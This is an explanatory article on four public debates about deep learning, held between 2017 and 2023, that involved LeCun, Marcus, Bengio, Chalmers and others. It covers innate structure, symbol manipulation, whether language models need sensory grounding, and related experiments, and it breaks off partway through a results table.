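# Four public debates on deep learning, language models and the road to AGI, 2017–2023

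## What were the four debates, and what did they dispute?

Between October 2017 and June 2023, AI researchers and their critics met on stage four times, in New York, Montreal and Toronto, to argue about deep learning. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce error on data, and nearly all of today's AI depends on it. In 2017 and 2019, the speakers argued about whether a machine could reach general intelligence mostly by learning from data, or whether its makers would have to build a good deal into it first. The March 2023 debate was about whether a program that learns from text understands any of it, and the June 2023 debate was about whether AI threatens human existence.

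Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke at three of the four debates. He was a professor at New York University (NYU) throughout, led AI research at Facebook in 2017, and by 2023 was chief AI scientist at Meta, formerly Facebook. Gary Marcus, his opponent in 2017, was a professor of psychology at NYU and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company. By 2019 he was professor emeritus and ran another company, Robust.AI. Yoshua Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he founded there. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. Max Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Melanie Mitchell was a professor at the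 Santa Fe Institute, where she studied abstraction and analogy in AI systems. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at NYU, moderated the 2017 debate and argued one side of the March 2023 debate.

| Date and place | Question or motion | Speakers by side | Moderator | Published audience vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 October 2017, NYU School of Law, New York | "Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?" | Yes: Marcus. No: LeCun | David Chalmers | None known |
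| 23 December 2019, Mila, Montreal | "The Best Way Forward For AI" (a title, with no formal motion) | Bengio and Marcus, with no formal sides | Vincent Boucher | None known |
| 24 March 2023, Cantor Film Center, NYU, New York | "Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?" | Yes: LeCun, Brenden Lake, Jacob Browning. No: Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick, Gary Lupyan | None named | None known |
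| 22 June 2023, Roy Thomson Hall, Toronto | "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" | For: Bengio, Tegmark. Against: LeCun, Mitchell | Rudyard Griffiths | Yes, before and after |

NYU's 2017 announcement does not name the moderator, but Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, says it was Chalmers. For the March 2023 debate, the programme of the conference that followed, The Philosophy of Deep Learning, lists six speakers but no chair. The Montreal organisers' page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, gives a title too vague for most people to vote for or against. According to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus put the question more precisely a year later, asking whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to get to artificial general intelligence. Only the Toronto event was designed as a contest. Munk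 Debates, a Canadian series, reports a small swing towards the side against the motion on its page *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, but the speakers did not share an exact definition. Marcus used the term to mean "human-level" AI, which does not specify which humans or which tasks.

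### Learning, building in, and symbols

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed formula to the total and passes the result to the next layer. For a photograph, the network's inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels, and its output might be the probability that the picture shows a cat. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a program compares an answer with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

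The simplest case has a single weight *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and *w* starts at 0.5. The output is 1, so the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to *w*, which here is −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. If each step moves *w* against the slope by 0.05 times its size, *w* rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44. Another step brings *w* to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52. With more steps, *w* approaches 1.5, a value the programmer never wrote down. Large networks adjust billions of weights at once in the same way.

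Even in this toy example, the programmer decided before training began that the output is proportional to the input. If the true relation is a curve, no number of examples will make the program fit it. The speakers used "innate machinery" to mean the structure or knowledge a system has before it learns anything, which in AI is whatever the designers build in, including choices like this one. Engineers also call these "priors". Stanford AI Lab's *Deep learning, structure and innate priors* (2018) covers a discussion four months after the first NYU debate, in which LeCun took up much the same question with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning.

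The standard example is convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so once it has learned to detect an edge or an ear in one corner, it can detect it anywhere. The designer builds in this identical treatment of positions rather than training the network to learn it. LeCun pioneered these networks, so he accepted that designers should build in some structure.

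Marcus gives the idea a compact form. He writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

*a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge, and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights, and leave everything else to *e*. Mathematicians have shown that no machine can be a completely blank slate. Marcus cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem of 1996, by which *a* cannot be zero, because any learner must generalise from its examples in some way, and no way is best for every problem. Systems differ greatly in how close they come to a blank slate. A 2015 program from the company DeepMind learned Atari video games starting with the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules of any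 game. DeepMind's later Go programs started with the rules, the layout of the board and a procedure for searching through moves and countermoves.

That search procedure belongs to an older tradition in AI, symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit symbols and variables by rules that apply to any value, as algebra and ordinary programs do. The rule "to double *x*, add *x* to itself" works even for a number that nobody has ever typed into a computer, because *x* can stand for any number. Such a program needs no examples, but somebody has to write the rules. A hybrid system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. The Go programs are hybrids in this sense because they use a network to guide a tree search.

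For decades the two traditions competed, especially over language. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace the symbolic side to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who proposed in 1957 that a set of formal rules could generate the well-formed sentences of a language. Programmers turned such rules into parsers. On the statistical side, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that computers might translate using statistics, and later researchers built models that estimated the probability of a string of words from how often its parts occurred together. For a long time the rules worked better. Neural networks had a strong revival in the 1980s under the name "connectionism", and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) treats today's language models as descendants of that movement.

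The dispute was also personal, at least online. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Marcus's year-long Twitter campaign against what he called the "imperialist" attitude of deep learning's proponents. Marcus pressed LeCun to say whether he put his faith in pure deep learning. The campaign led up to the Montreal debate, which was remarkably civil.

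### Nativists and empiricists

The engineering disputes reflected a much older disagreement about people between nativists, who hold that much of the mind is built in, and empiricists, who hold that most of it comes from experience. Plato took the nativist side in the *Meno*, where an enslaved boy with no schooling turns out to know some geometry. In the seventeenth century, John Locke compared the mind at birth to white paper. In the twentieth, Chomsky argued that children could not learn language as they do unless they were born with a "language acquisition device", while the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine defended empiricist accounts. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), which uses the older name "rationalism" for Chomsky's side, reports a consensus that Chomsky won.

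The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness applied this quarrel about children to machines in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, which it announced as a "nature-nurture" debate in the foundations of AI. Advocates of deep learning, including LeCun, expected AI systems to gain most of their abilities through general mechanisms for learning from the environment. Critics such as Marcus expected such systems to remain limited unless they incorporated much more innate "domain-specific" machinery, meaning machinery for one subject, such as language or the behaviour of physical objects.

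The disagreement is mostly about domain-specific innate structure. No serious nativist denies learning, and Marcus points out that Chomsky's device is itself a mechanism for learning. Most empiricists don't believe in a literally blank slate either. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, argued this in a talk at The Philosophy of Deep Learning on the morning after the March 2023 debate. He said critics often tie deep learning to the radical empiricism of behaviourists like Skinner, when most research in the field fits better with Locke, David Hume and William James. Those philosophers allowed the mind active faculties such as memory, imagination and attention, provided that each was general-purpose. An empiricist in this sense can accept a lot of built-in structure. Convolution is hard to classify, because it suits both images and Go boards but doesn't help in domains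 where position is meaningless.

In 2017 few AI researchers framed their work this way. Marcus recalls that Chalmers searched Google for "nativism AI" a few weeks before the debate and got a "did you mean" message.

### From design to understanding and danger

The questions changed with the arrival of the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words; Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In training, the model receives a stretch of real text, such as "The cat is on the", and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If the next token is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the error is the negative logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. If the model had given it 0.5,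 the error would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, as in the toy example, and repeats this across the whole collection of text.

To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive. Most LLMs use a design called the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, the year of the first debate. Its main mechanism, self-attention, lets the model weigh every earlier token when it processes the current one. The model can then, for instance, link the pronoun "it" to the noun it refers to. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers so that people can talk to it.

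These models improved largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and more parameters (mostly weights), with little change in design. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. Meta trained the largest version of its 2023 model Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. As computing power, data and parameters grow together, prediction error falls fairly regularly, and abilities appear that smaller models lacked.

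OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, ten days before the next debate, at NYU. These models plainly handled language, so the dispute moved on from what a learning machine would need in order to do so, which had still been an open question at the Montreal debate in 2019. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, was about whether such models can genuinely think about the world and mean what they say. Sensory grounding is a link between words or symbols and the world through perception or bodily action, and a model trained only on text has no such link of its own.

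The same products brought the danger closer, or made it seem closer. Munk Debates cited ChatGPT's debut as the reason for its June event. By then Tegmark had helped lead a public letter, backed by Elon Musk and more than a thousand others, that called for a moratorium on training more powerful models. When Griffiths interviewed the four speakers beforehand for The Hub (2023), he took "existential" in the Toronto motion to mean the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it could not recover.

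The interviews also show that some researchers were more surprised than others. Tegmark said that three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought AI was decades away from mastering language. LeCun told Griffiths that Hinton, an old friend, had recently had "some sort of epiphany" and now thought human-level AI was perhaps 20 years away, rather than 50 or 100. LeCun himself was much less surprised. He said the public had seen a product appear overnight, while researchers had watched steady progress and had been surprised two or three years before.

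The old camps broke up as the debates changed subject. LeCun, who had defended learning against Marcus in 2017, argued in March 2023 that language models need something text cannot give them. He still favored learning over innate knowledge, since a machine could learn what was missing from video or from moving about. But in June he and Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for deep learning, took opposite sides on whether the field they had helped to create was a threat to everyone.

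## Does AI need built-in knowledge or symbols?

Marcus came to the 2017 debate with a list of ten things he thought an AI system might need before it learned anything. He took some from his own book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and the rest from the work of Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who studies what infants understand about the world. He published the list in January 2018. The descriptions here are simplified.

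| Candidate | What it would give a machine |
| --- | --- |
| Objects | A way to represent a cup as a thing, and not just as a patch of colour |
| Algebra-like structure | Wholes made of parts, as in a formula or a sentence |
| Operations on variables | Rules that work for any value, such as doubling *x* |
| Types and tokens | The difference between dogs in general and this dog |
| Sets, places, paths, obstacles, lasting individuals | A basic map of what is where, and of what is still the same thing as before |
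| Affordances | What an object is good for: a cup holds water |
| Continuity in space and time | A ball that rolls behind a screen does not jump across the room |
| Causality | The difference between making something happen and merely coming first |
| Translational invariance | An object is the same object wherever it appears in view |
| Costs and benefits | A way to weigh one action against another |

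He later called leaving time off the list a glaring omission. In his formula, cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), most of the list belongs to *r* (innate formats) and some to *a* (innate algorithms). Very little is *k* (innate knowledge), and much is left to *e* (experience).

Chalmers pressed LeCun on which of the ten had to be innate. By Marcus's account, LeCun answered that none did and proposed no others. Marcus concluded that LeCun wanted *a*, *r* and *k* all to approach zero. This account comes from LeCun's opponent, but LeCun explained his own position at length twice in the next four months.

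In a lecture six weeks after the debate, LeCun left open how much prior structure animals need. He put his own hopes in prediction, according to Vodrahalli's (2017) notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*. A network trained on labelled photographs gets perhaps one word of feedback per image, and a program that plays a game may get only a win or a loss at the end. A machine that tries to predict the next frames of a video gets far more feedback, because it can check its guess against every pixel. LeCun thought common sense was largely this ability to fill in blanks, such as the hidden half of a face. If a machine could learn it by watching, nobody would have to build in knowledge of objects or causes. But many futures are possible, and a network that minimises squared error averages them into a blur. LeCun's remedy was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to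 tell generated predictions from real frames, and he reported that it gave sharper images.

The other occasion was the Stanford discussion with Manning. Its moderator, Abigail See (2018), wrote that LeCun called structure a "necessary evil", while Manning called it a necessary good. LeCun objected that any built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon go out of date. He guessed that even his own convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He still accepted some structure, rather than "zero", as a way to make training practical, but claimed that a similar network without it would do just as well and only take longer to train.

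### Convolution and AlphaZero

Marcus's best evidence against LeCun came from LeCun's own work. Convolution builds in translational invariance, one of the ten items on Marcus's list. Marcus also quotes LeCun's 1989 justification for the design, which was that networks generalise better as the amount of built-in knowledge increases.

This is good evidence that the right structure helps when data and computing power are limited, but weaker evidence that a machine can't do without it. LeCun argued at Stanford that the brain has no innate convolution, yet learns the same edge detectors as a convolutional network. But the brain has a lot of other innate structure. Marcus cites experiments in which the basic layout of a newborn brain forms even when its cells can't pass signals across synapses, which is the main way experience could shape it. He also rejects the idea that evolution is just learning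 on a longer timescale. He sees evolution as the way animals came to have prior knowledge, so it can't be an alternative to having any.

Marcus's other example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind had presented its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as mastering Go "without human knowledge". But both programs rely heavily on Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that DeepMind's programmers wrote by hand. The search explores sequences of moves and replies from the current position, keeps statistics on how each sequence turns out, and spends more effort on the promising ones. A neural network guides it by estimating which moves are promising and who is winning. AlphaGo Zero also exploited the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected. DeepMind left this out for chess, where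 it isn't true, a decision that required human knowledge of the games.

Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero was no blank slate, but it is less clear what this implies for his list of ten candidates for what to build in. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the earlier versions that had studied them, so removing that kind of knowledge made the program stronger. Tree search isn't on the list, and Marcus thought people probably learn to look ahead in games rather than being born doing it. He guessed that DeepMind had tried its Atari program, which had no tree search, on Go and failed. He also conceded that the positive case for built-in knowledge was the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps across many different kinds of problem.

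### Copying odd numbers

By the Montreal debate in 2019, Marcus was putting more weight on symbols. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), which he wrote within two months of the debate, returns to an example he first published in 1998. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, so 0010 should give 0010 and 1010 should give 1010. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. When tested on odd numbers, a standard network typically turns 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110, while people copy them without difficulty.

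The arithmetic of training explains why. Take the simplest version, in which each output *yᵢ* is a weighted sum of the inputs *xⱼ*. If *tᵢ* is the correct output, training changes each weight by an amount proportional to

−(*yᵢ* − *tᵢ*) × *xⱼ*

The last input is 0 in every training example, so this product is 0 for every weight that leads out of it, and those weights keep their random starting values. The correct last output is also always 0, so training pushes the weights from the other inputs to the last output towards 0. When the input is 0011, the last output therefore depends almost entirely on a weight that training never changed. Marcus reported that adding hidden layers didn't help.

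Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) recall in *Extrapolation in NLP* that many readers ridiculed this test. They explain that the odd numbers differ from the training data in a direction in which the training data never vary, so there is no uniquely correct way to extrapolate. They also found four easy fixes. One is a mere trick, which feeds the digit 0 to the network as the number 1 and the digit 1 as the number 0. A better one is convolution, in which every position shares the same weights, so whatever the network learns about copying the first digits also applies to the last one.

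Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared an ordinary single-layer network with a convolutional one. They trained both on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the 16 odd ones, over 100 runs. Both were perfect on the even numbers. On the odd numbers, the ordinary network scored 12% and the convolutional one 100%.

The result is awkward for both sides. The convolutional design dates from 1980, almost two decades before Marcus set his challenge, so neural networks could already pass his test. But they could do so because a designer saw that all the positions should work the same way and built that into the network.

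The same weakness appears in less artificial work. Mitchell and colleagues tested a program that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. It recognised about 86% of the contradictions in a standard test, but only 78% when they swapped the sentences in each pair, although the order doesn't affect whether two sentences contradict each other. A version with that symmetry built in scored about 85% both ways.

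### Bengio's System 2

Bengio agreed that networks were weak outside the range of their training data, and wanted to fix this within deep learning. He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), from the same research programme, gives the example of a driver who can chat with a passenger while driving on a familiar road (System 1) but has to stop and think at a road block (System 2).

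*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) relies mainly on attention. It starts from a network whose internal state *h* holds everything the network currently represents. An attention mechanism picks a few elements from *h* to form a much smaller state *c*, which plays the part of a conscious thought. A good *c* supports a short, useful statement about the world. Predicting every pixel of a collapsing pile of blocks is hopeless, but "the pile will fall off the table" involves few variables and may be easy to predict. Chaining such thoughts together would amount to reasoning. Bengio noted that these thoughts closely resemble the facts and rules of classical AI, but said he wasn't proposing a return to those.

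Modular networks and causal learning made up the rest of the programme. Bengio wanted networks that divide into parts, each handling one mechanism in the world. Changes usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. For example, closing the curtains changes the light in a room but not gravity. A network that has separated causes correctly should then need to relearn only one part, so how quickly it adapts is a clue to whether the separation is right.

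Marcus was sympathetic to all this but didn't think it would be enough. He pointed to GPT-2's response to a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. It gave the new total as seventeen. He argued that systems without structured internal models of the world would never become reliable.

### An argument about two words

Some of the disagreement was about vocabulary. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that the two found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. Their exchange after the debate supports this. On 26 December Marcus published a post accusing deep learning of a "pivot", and Bengio replied the same day. The next day Marcus answered with "A research program is not a set of techniques", and Bengio posted his definition of deep learning. On New Year's Day Marcus published another post on "terminology".

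Definitions of deep learning differed. In a 2018 tweet that appears in The Next Web's *World-renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), LeCun defined it as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions. Gradient-based learning adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, and it can be used with almost any architecture. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that Bengio, in the debate, had defined the field as committed only to being neurologically based. If deep learning is that broad, it is hard to say what would count as moving beyond it.

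The word "symbol" was just as ambiguous. For Marcus, symbol manipulation requires variables, instances (the particular values), bindings that tie the two together, and operations that work on any variable. He counts any code that stands for something as a symbol, including a network's output unit for a word. By that standard every network has symbols, and the question is whether it has the operations. Marcus noticed that Bengio had talked in the debate about passing variables by name, a standard symbolic technique. Yet Marcus later wrote in the magazine Noema that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation in the same debate. Both accounts can be true if Bengio used the term to mean hand-written rules and Marcus used it to mean any mechanism that does the same job.

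Bengio expected that deep learning could achieve the symbol-like computation that people perform, on a very different substrate from classical AI. Marcus replied that researchers should test this by looking inside a successful network to see whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. He would count a match as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, and the absence of any match as a defeat for symbols.

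Neither organiser is known to have polled its audience. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness admitted people first come, first served, without registration, and Montreal.AI streamed its two-hour debate live. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* reported that both Montreal speakers saw a need for the two camps to work together. Montreal.AI held sequels in December 2020 and December 2022. Synced reported that Marcus moderated three panels at the 2020 event. The 2022 event was an online debate on AGI, which Stevenson (2023) described in *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate*.

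### Looking inside the networks

Researchers have since run something close to Marcus's test, using a task he made famous. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). After two minutes of listening, the infants could tell the patterns apart in entirely new syllables. Neural networks of the time couldn't, for much the same reason that they couldn't copy odd numbers.

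Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a version of this task to Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. The model saw two complete examples made of arbitrary tokens and had to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time. The researchers then traced how, and found three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the components that let a model relate one token to another:

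1. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one by its role, A or B, whatever the token is.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the sequence of roles to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in the late layers look up the token that has that role in the unfinished example.

To test whether the early heads encoded roles, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token played A in one and B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer the other rule would give. The mechanism matches Marcus's four requirements rather well. The roles are variables, the tokens are instances, the third stage depends on bindings between them, and the second stage is an operation on variables. However, the experiment covers only one simple task, on which an ordinary program would score 100%.

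Nobody at Meta wrote those stages into the model, but they might still have come from the design of the Transformer. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch. They changed each network's internal activity to swap the role A for B, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. The rate rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it rose from 5% when the network was trained on two rules to 95% when it was trained on ten. Removing features of the Transformer that seemed useful for symbols made little difference. Even a plain multilayer perceptron, the kind of network that fails Marcus's copying test, developed the same signs of symbolic computation.

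Li and Webb also ran a test similar to the odd-number problem. They trained networks on tokens that appeared only as A or only as B, then reversed the roles. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed, but those with larger vocabularies handled the reversal, so variety in the data made up for the gap. This supports LeCun's position in 2017, since the networks learned the machinery, but also Marcus's view that abstract reasoning needs something like variables. Bengio's 2019 bet comes closest to describing the result.

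The strongest remaining nativist argument is about efficiency. Infants needed two minutes where Li and Webb's networks needed many thousands of examples, although the infants already had seven months of experience. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) objects that architecture does matter, since Transformers handle language better than the recurrent networks before them, and that people learn to talk without reading the internet. Learned mechanisms can also be fragile. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that a model trained only on text tended to match items by their position, a brittle shortcut, and that training on images shifted it towards a more robust, symbolic method.

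### Proofs and hybrids

In November 2026, nearly seven years after Marcus presented GPT-2's seventeen frogs, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Whether such a proof counts as an achievement of neural networks or of hybrids depends on what ran alongside the network. A model that writes out a proof unaided is a pure network, but one that also runs programs, or submits each attempt to a proof checker and tries again, is a hybrid like AlphaZero.

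Proof checkers are a pure case of symbol manipulation, because they accept a step only if it follows by explicit rules. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, came with a proof checked in the language Lean. This shows that symbolic software verified the proof, but not whether it helped to find it, since a checker can also confirm a finished proof.

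Marcus and his critics argued about one case of this question in 2019, when OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. Marcus pointed out that a hand-written program, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out the moves and the network had only learned to turn the cube. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, others replied that with more training the robot could have learned to solve the cube too. This reply is stronger for mathematics, because a network that writes formal proofs has learned to do much of the symbolic work itself.

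Another of Marcus's objections has held up better. In 2020 he wrote that the triumphs of learning over human knowledge came from closed-ended problems such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A program can check whether a proof is correct, just as it can tell who won a game of Go, but there is no comparable check for a business plan. But the gap could equally come from a shortage of reliable feedback to learn from, so it isn't evidence for innate machinery in particular.

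## Does a language model need senses to understand?

In 2017 LeCun argued that a machine could learn nearly everything it needed from data, but by March 2023 he was arguing that text was too limited a kind of data for this. That dispute is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a computer come to mean anything. *I, Large Language Model* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words and never to the things they refer to. Harnad answered that a system has to connect symbols to the world through its senses, so that the word "red" is linked to seeing red.

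The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used this argument against language models in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them, until the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) quotes their conclusion that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" of intelligence, because it can't connect its utterances to the world. Unlike the messages the octopus intercepts, an LLM's training text contains plenty about bears and sticks, so the example is a weaker test of the claim than it seemed in 2020.

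### The six speakers

LeCun gave the broadest yes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he said that intelligence can't appear without grounding in some reality, though that reality could be simulated, because an environment is much richer than anything language can express. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared the data a language model and a child take in. An LLM trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each has taken in 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 10 bytes a second. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 50 times as much.

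The comparison counts raw bytes, but most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with several studies that found that people born blind, who receive none of this data, represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

In a 2022 essay, the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun had argued that an LLM has no body and no lasting world to be aware of, so its knowledge "begins and ends with more words". Brenden Lake, who studies how people and machines learn concepts, and the psychologist Gregory Murphy had argued in a paper comparing people and AI systems that word meaning must rest on perception and action in both. Lake's answer that a language model does need senses is strongest as a claim about understanding words as people do. A program could use the word "cup" competently and still lack what a person knows from picking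 up cups.

Ellie Pavlick, a computational linguist, had the most direct evidence for the view that a language model can understand without senses. As Chalmers describes her work, a model trained on text about colours or directions arranges them internally in nearly the same pattern as a model also trained on images. If orange lies between red and yellow in one, it does in the other. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) also reports that a simple linear formula can convert a text-only model's internal representations into those of a model trained on images and text.

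Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen reported something similar the day after the debate. He compared three language models with two vision models and found that the language models converged towards the same structure. His abstract, in the programme of The Philosophy of Deep Learning, also addresses an objection from the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that training text includes code and tables, which may provide some grounding. Søgaard replied that this probably plays a minor role, because simpler models built on more abstract word statistics show the same match.

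The psychologist Gary Lupyan studies how language shapes human thought. In 2019 he and two colleagues argued that patterns of word use carry a good deal of information about how things look, which would help explain what blind people know about appearances. On this view, people also get much of their "sensory" knowledge from words. Chalmers agreed that a language model doesn't need senses to understand, but he made exceptions.

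ptheodoni (2023), who was in the room, wrote in *my question on the debate on whether language models require sensory grounding* that the six speakers seemed to give independent talks on a similar subject, and that the evening lacked a clear definition of understanding. No audience vote is known.

### Chalmers's floating man

Chalmers starts by setting out the grounding argument as a syllogism:

1. Language models have no senses.
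2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models have no genuine thought.

He has some doubts about the first premise, because text input might count as a sense, but he mainly disputes the second. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch each other. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed, which suggests that thinking doesn't require sensing.

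The floating man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may feel his own body, so Chalmers instead imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might think only about arithmetic, and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in that description seems incoherent, and Chalmers holds that what is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

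The most serious reason to think that a language model needs senses would be a discovery that part of all thinking depends on them. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that sensory experience is part of every concept. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". He gives the same reply to theories that the body or the environment is part of thought. The evidence for them suggests that *some* thinking works this way, but the grounding argument works only if *all* thinking does.

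A pure thinker would still have large gaps in its understanding. It couldn't fully grasp redness, pain or how to ride a bicycle, and perhaps not space either. Nor could it think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers thinks language largely fills this last gap. A system that reads "Obama is from Hawaii" encounters a name whose use traces back through other speakers to him. Most people who can think about Obama have no closer connection to him than that. If Chalmers is right, text supplies some of the link to the world that Harnad asked for.

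This argument shows at most that a thinker without senses is possible. It leaves open whether training on text produces one, and Chalmers says he hasn't argued that LLMs can think. LeCun could accept the argument and still maintain that text is a hopeless way to build an intelligent machine.

Chalmers's other argument addresses this more directly. If senses matter to thought in general, then a multimodal model, which processes images or sound as well as text, should do better even on tasks posed entirely in words. In his slides for the debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) says that this was the natural expectation before LLMs. But OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without images on law school exams and other standardised tests, and the two versions typically did about equally well. Where the multimodal version did better, the difference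 was small, and Chalmers suggests that the training images may simply have contained facts missing from the text.

Chalmers expects the difference to vanish for powerful models given the same information, since text can convey a picture by describing every pixel. He accepts that training text written by people with senses provides an indirect sort of sensory grounding, but points out that a text-only model can have it too.

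He concludes in his slides that LLMs don't need sensory grounding to think and understand, though some sorts of both do require it, and that they don't need it to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. His answer to whether current LLMs understand is "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He thought current models might behave as if they understand but might lack the experience of understanding. Beyond that distinction, he thought the question was only about what the word "understand" means.

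### Comparing models with people

Later experiments mostly support the exceptions that Chalmers allowed. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words, using the same instructions that thousands of people had already followed. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses. Others were about sensing (how far people experience a flower by smelling it) or movement (how far they experience it through actions of the torso).

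People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues took that disagreement into account. For each kind of rating, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the kinds of rating for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Trained on images? | Non-sensory ratings (of 7) | Sensory ratings (of 6) | Movement ratings (of 5) |
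| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
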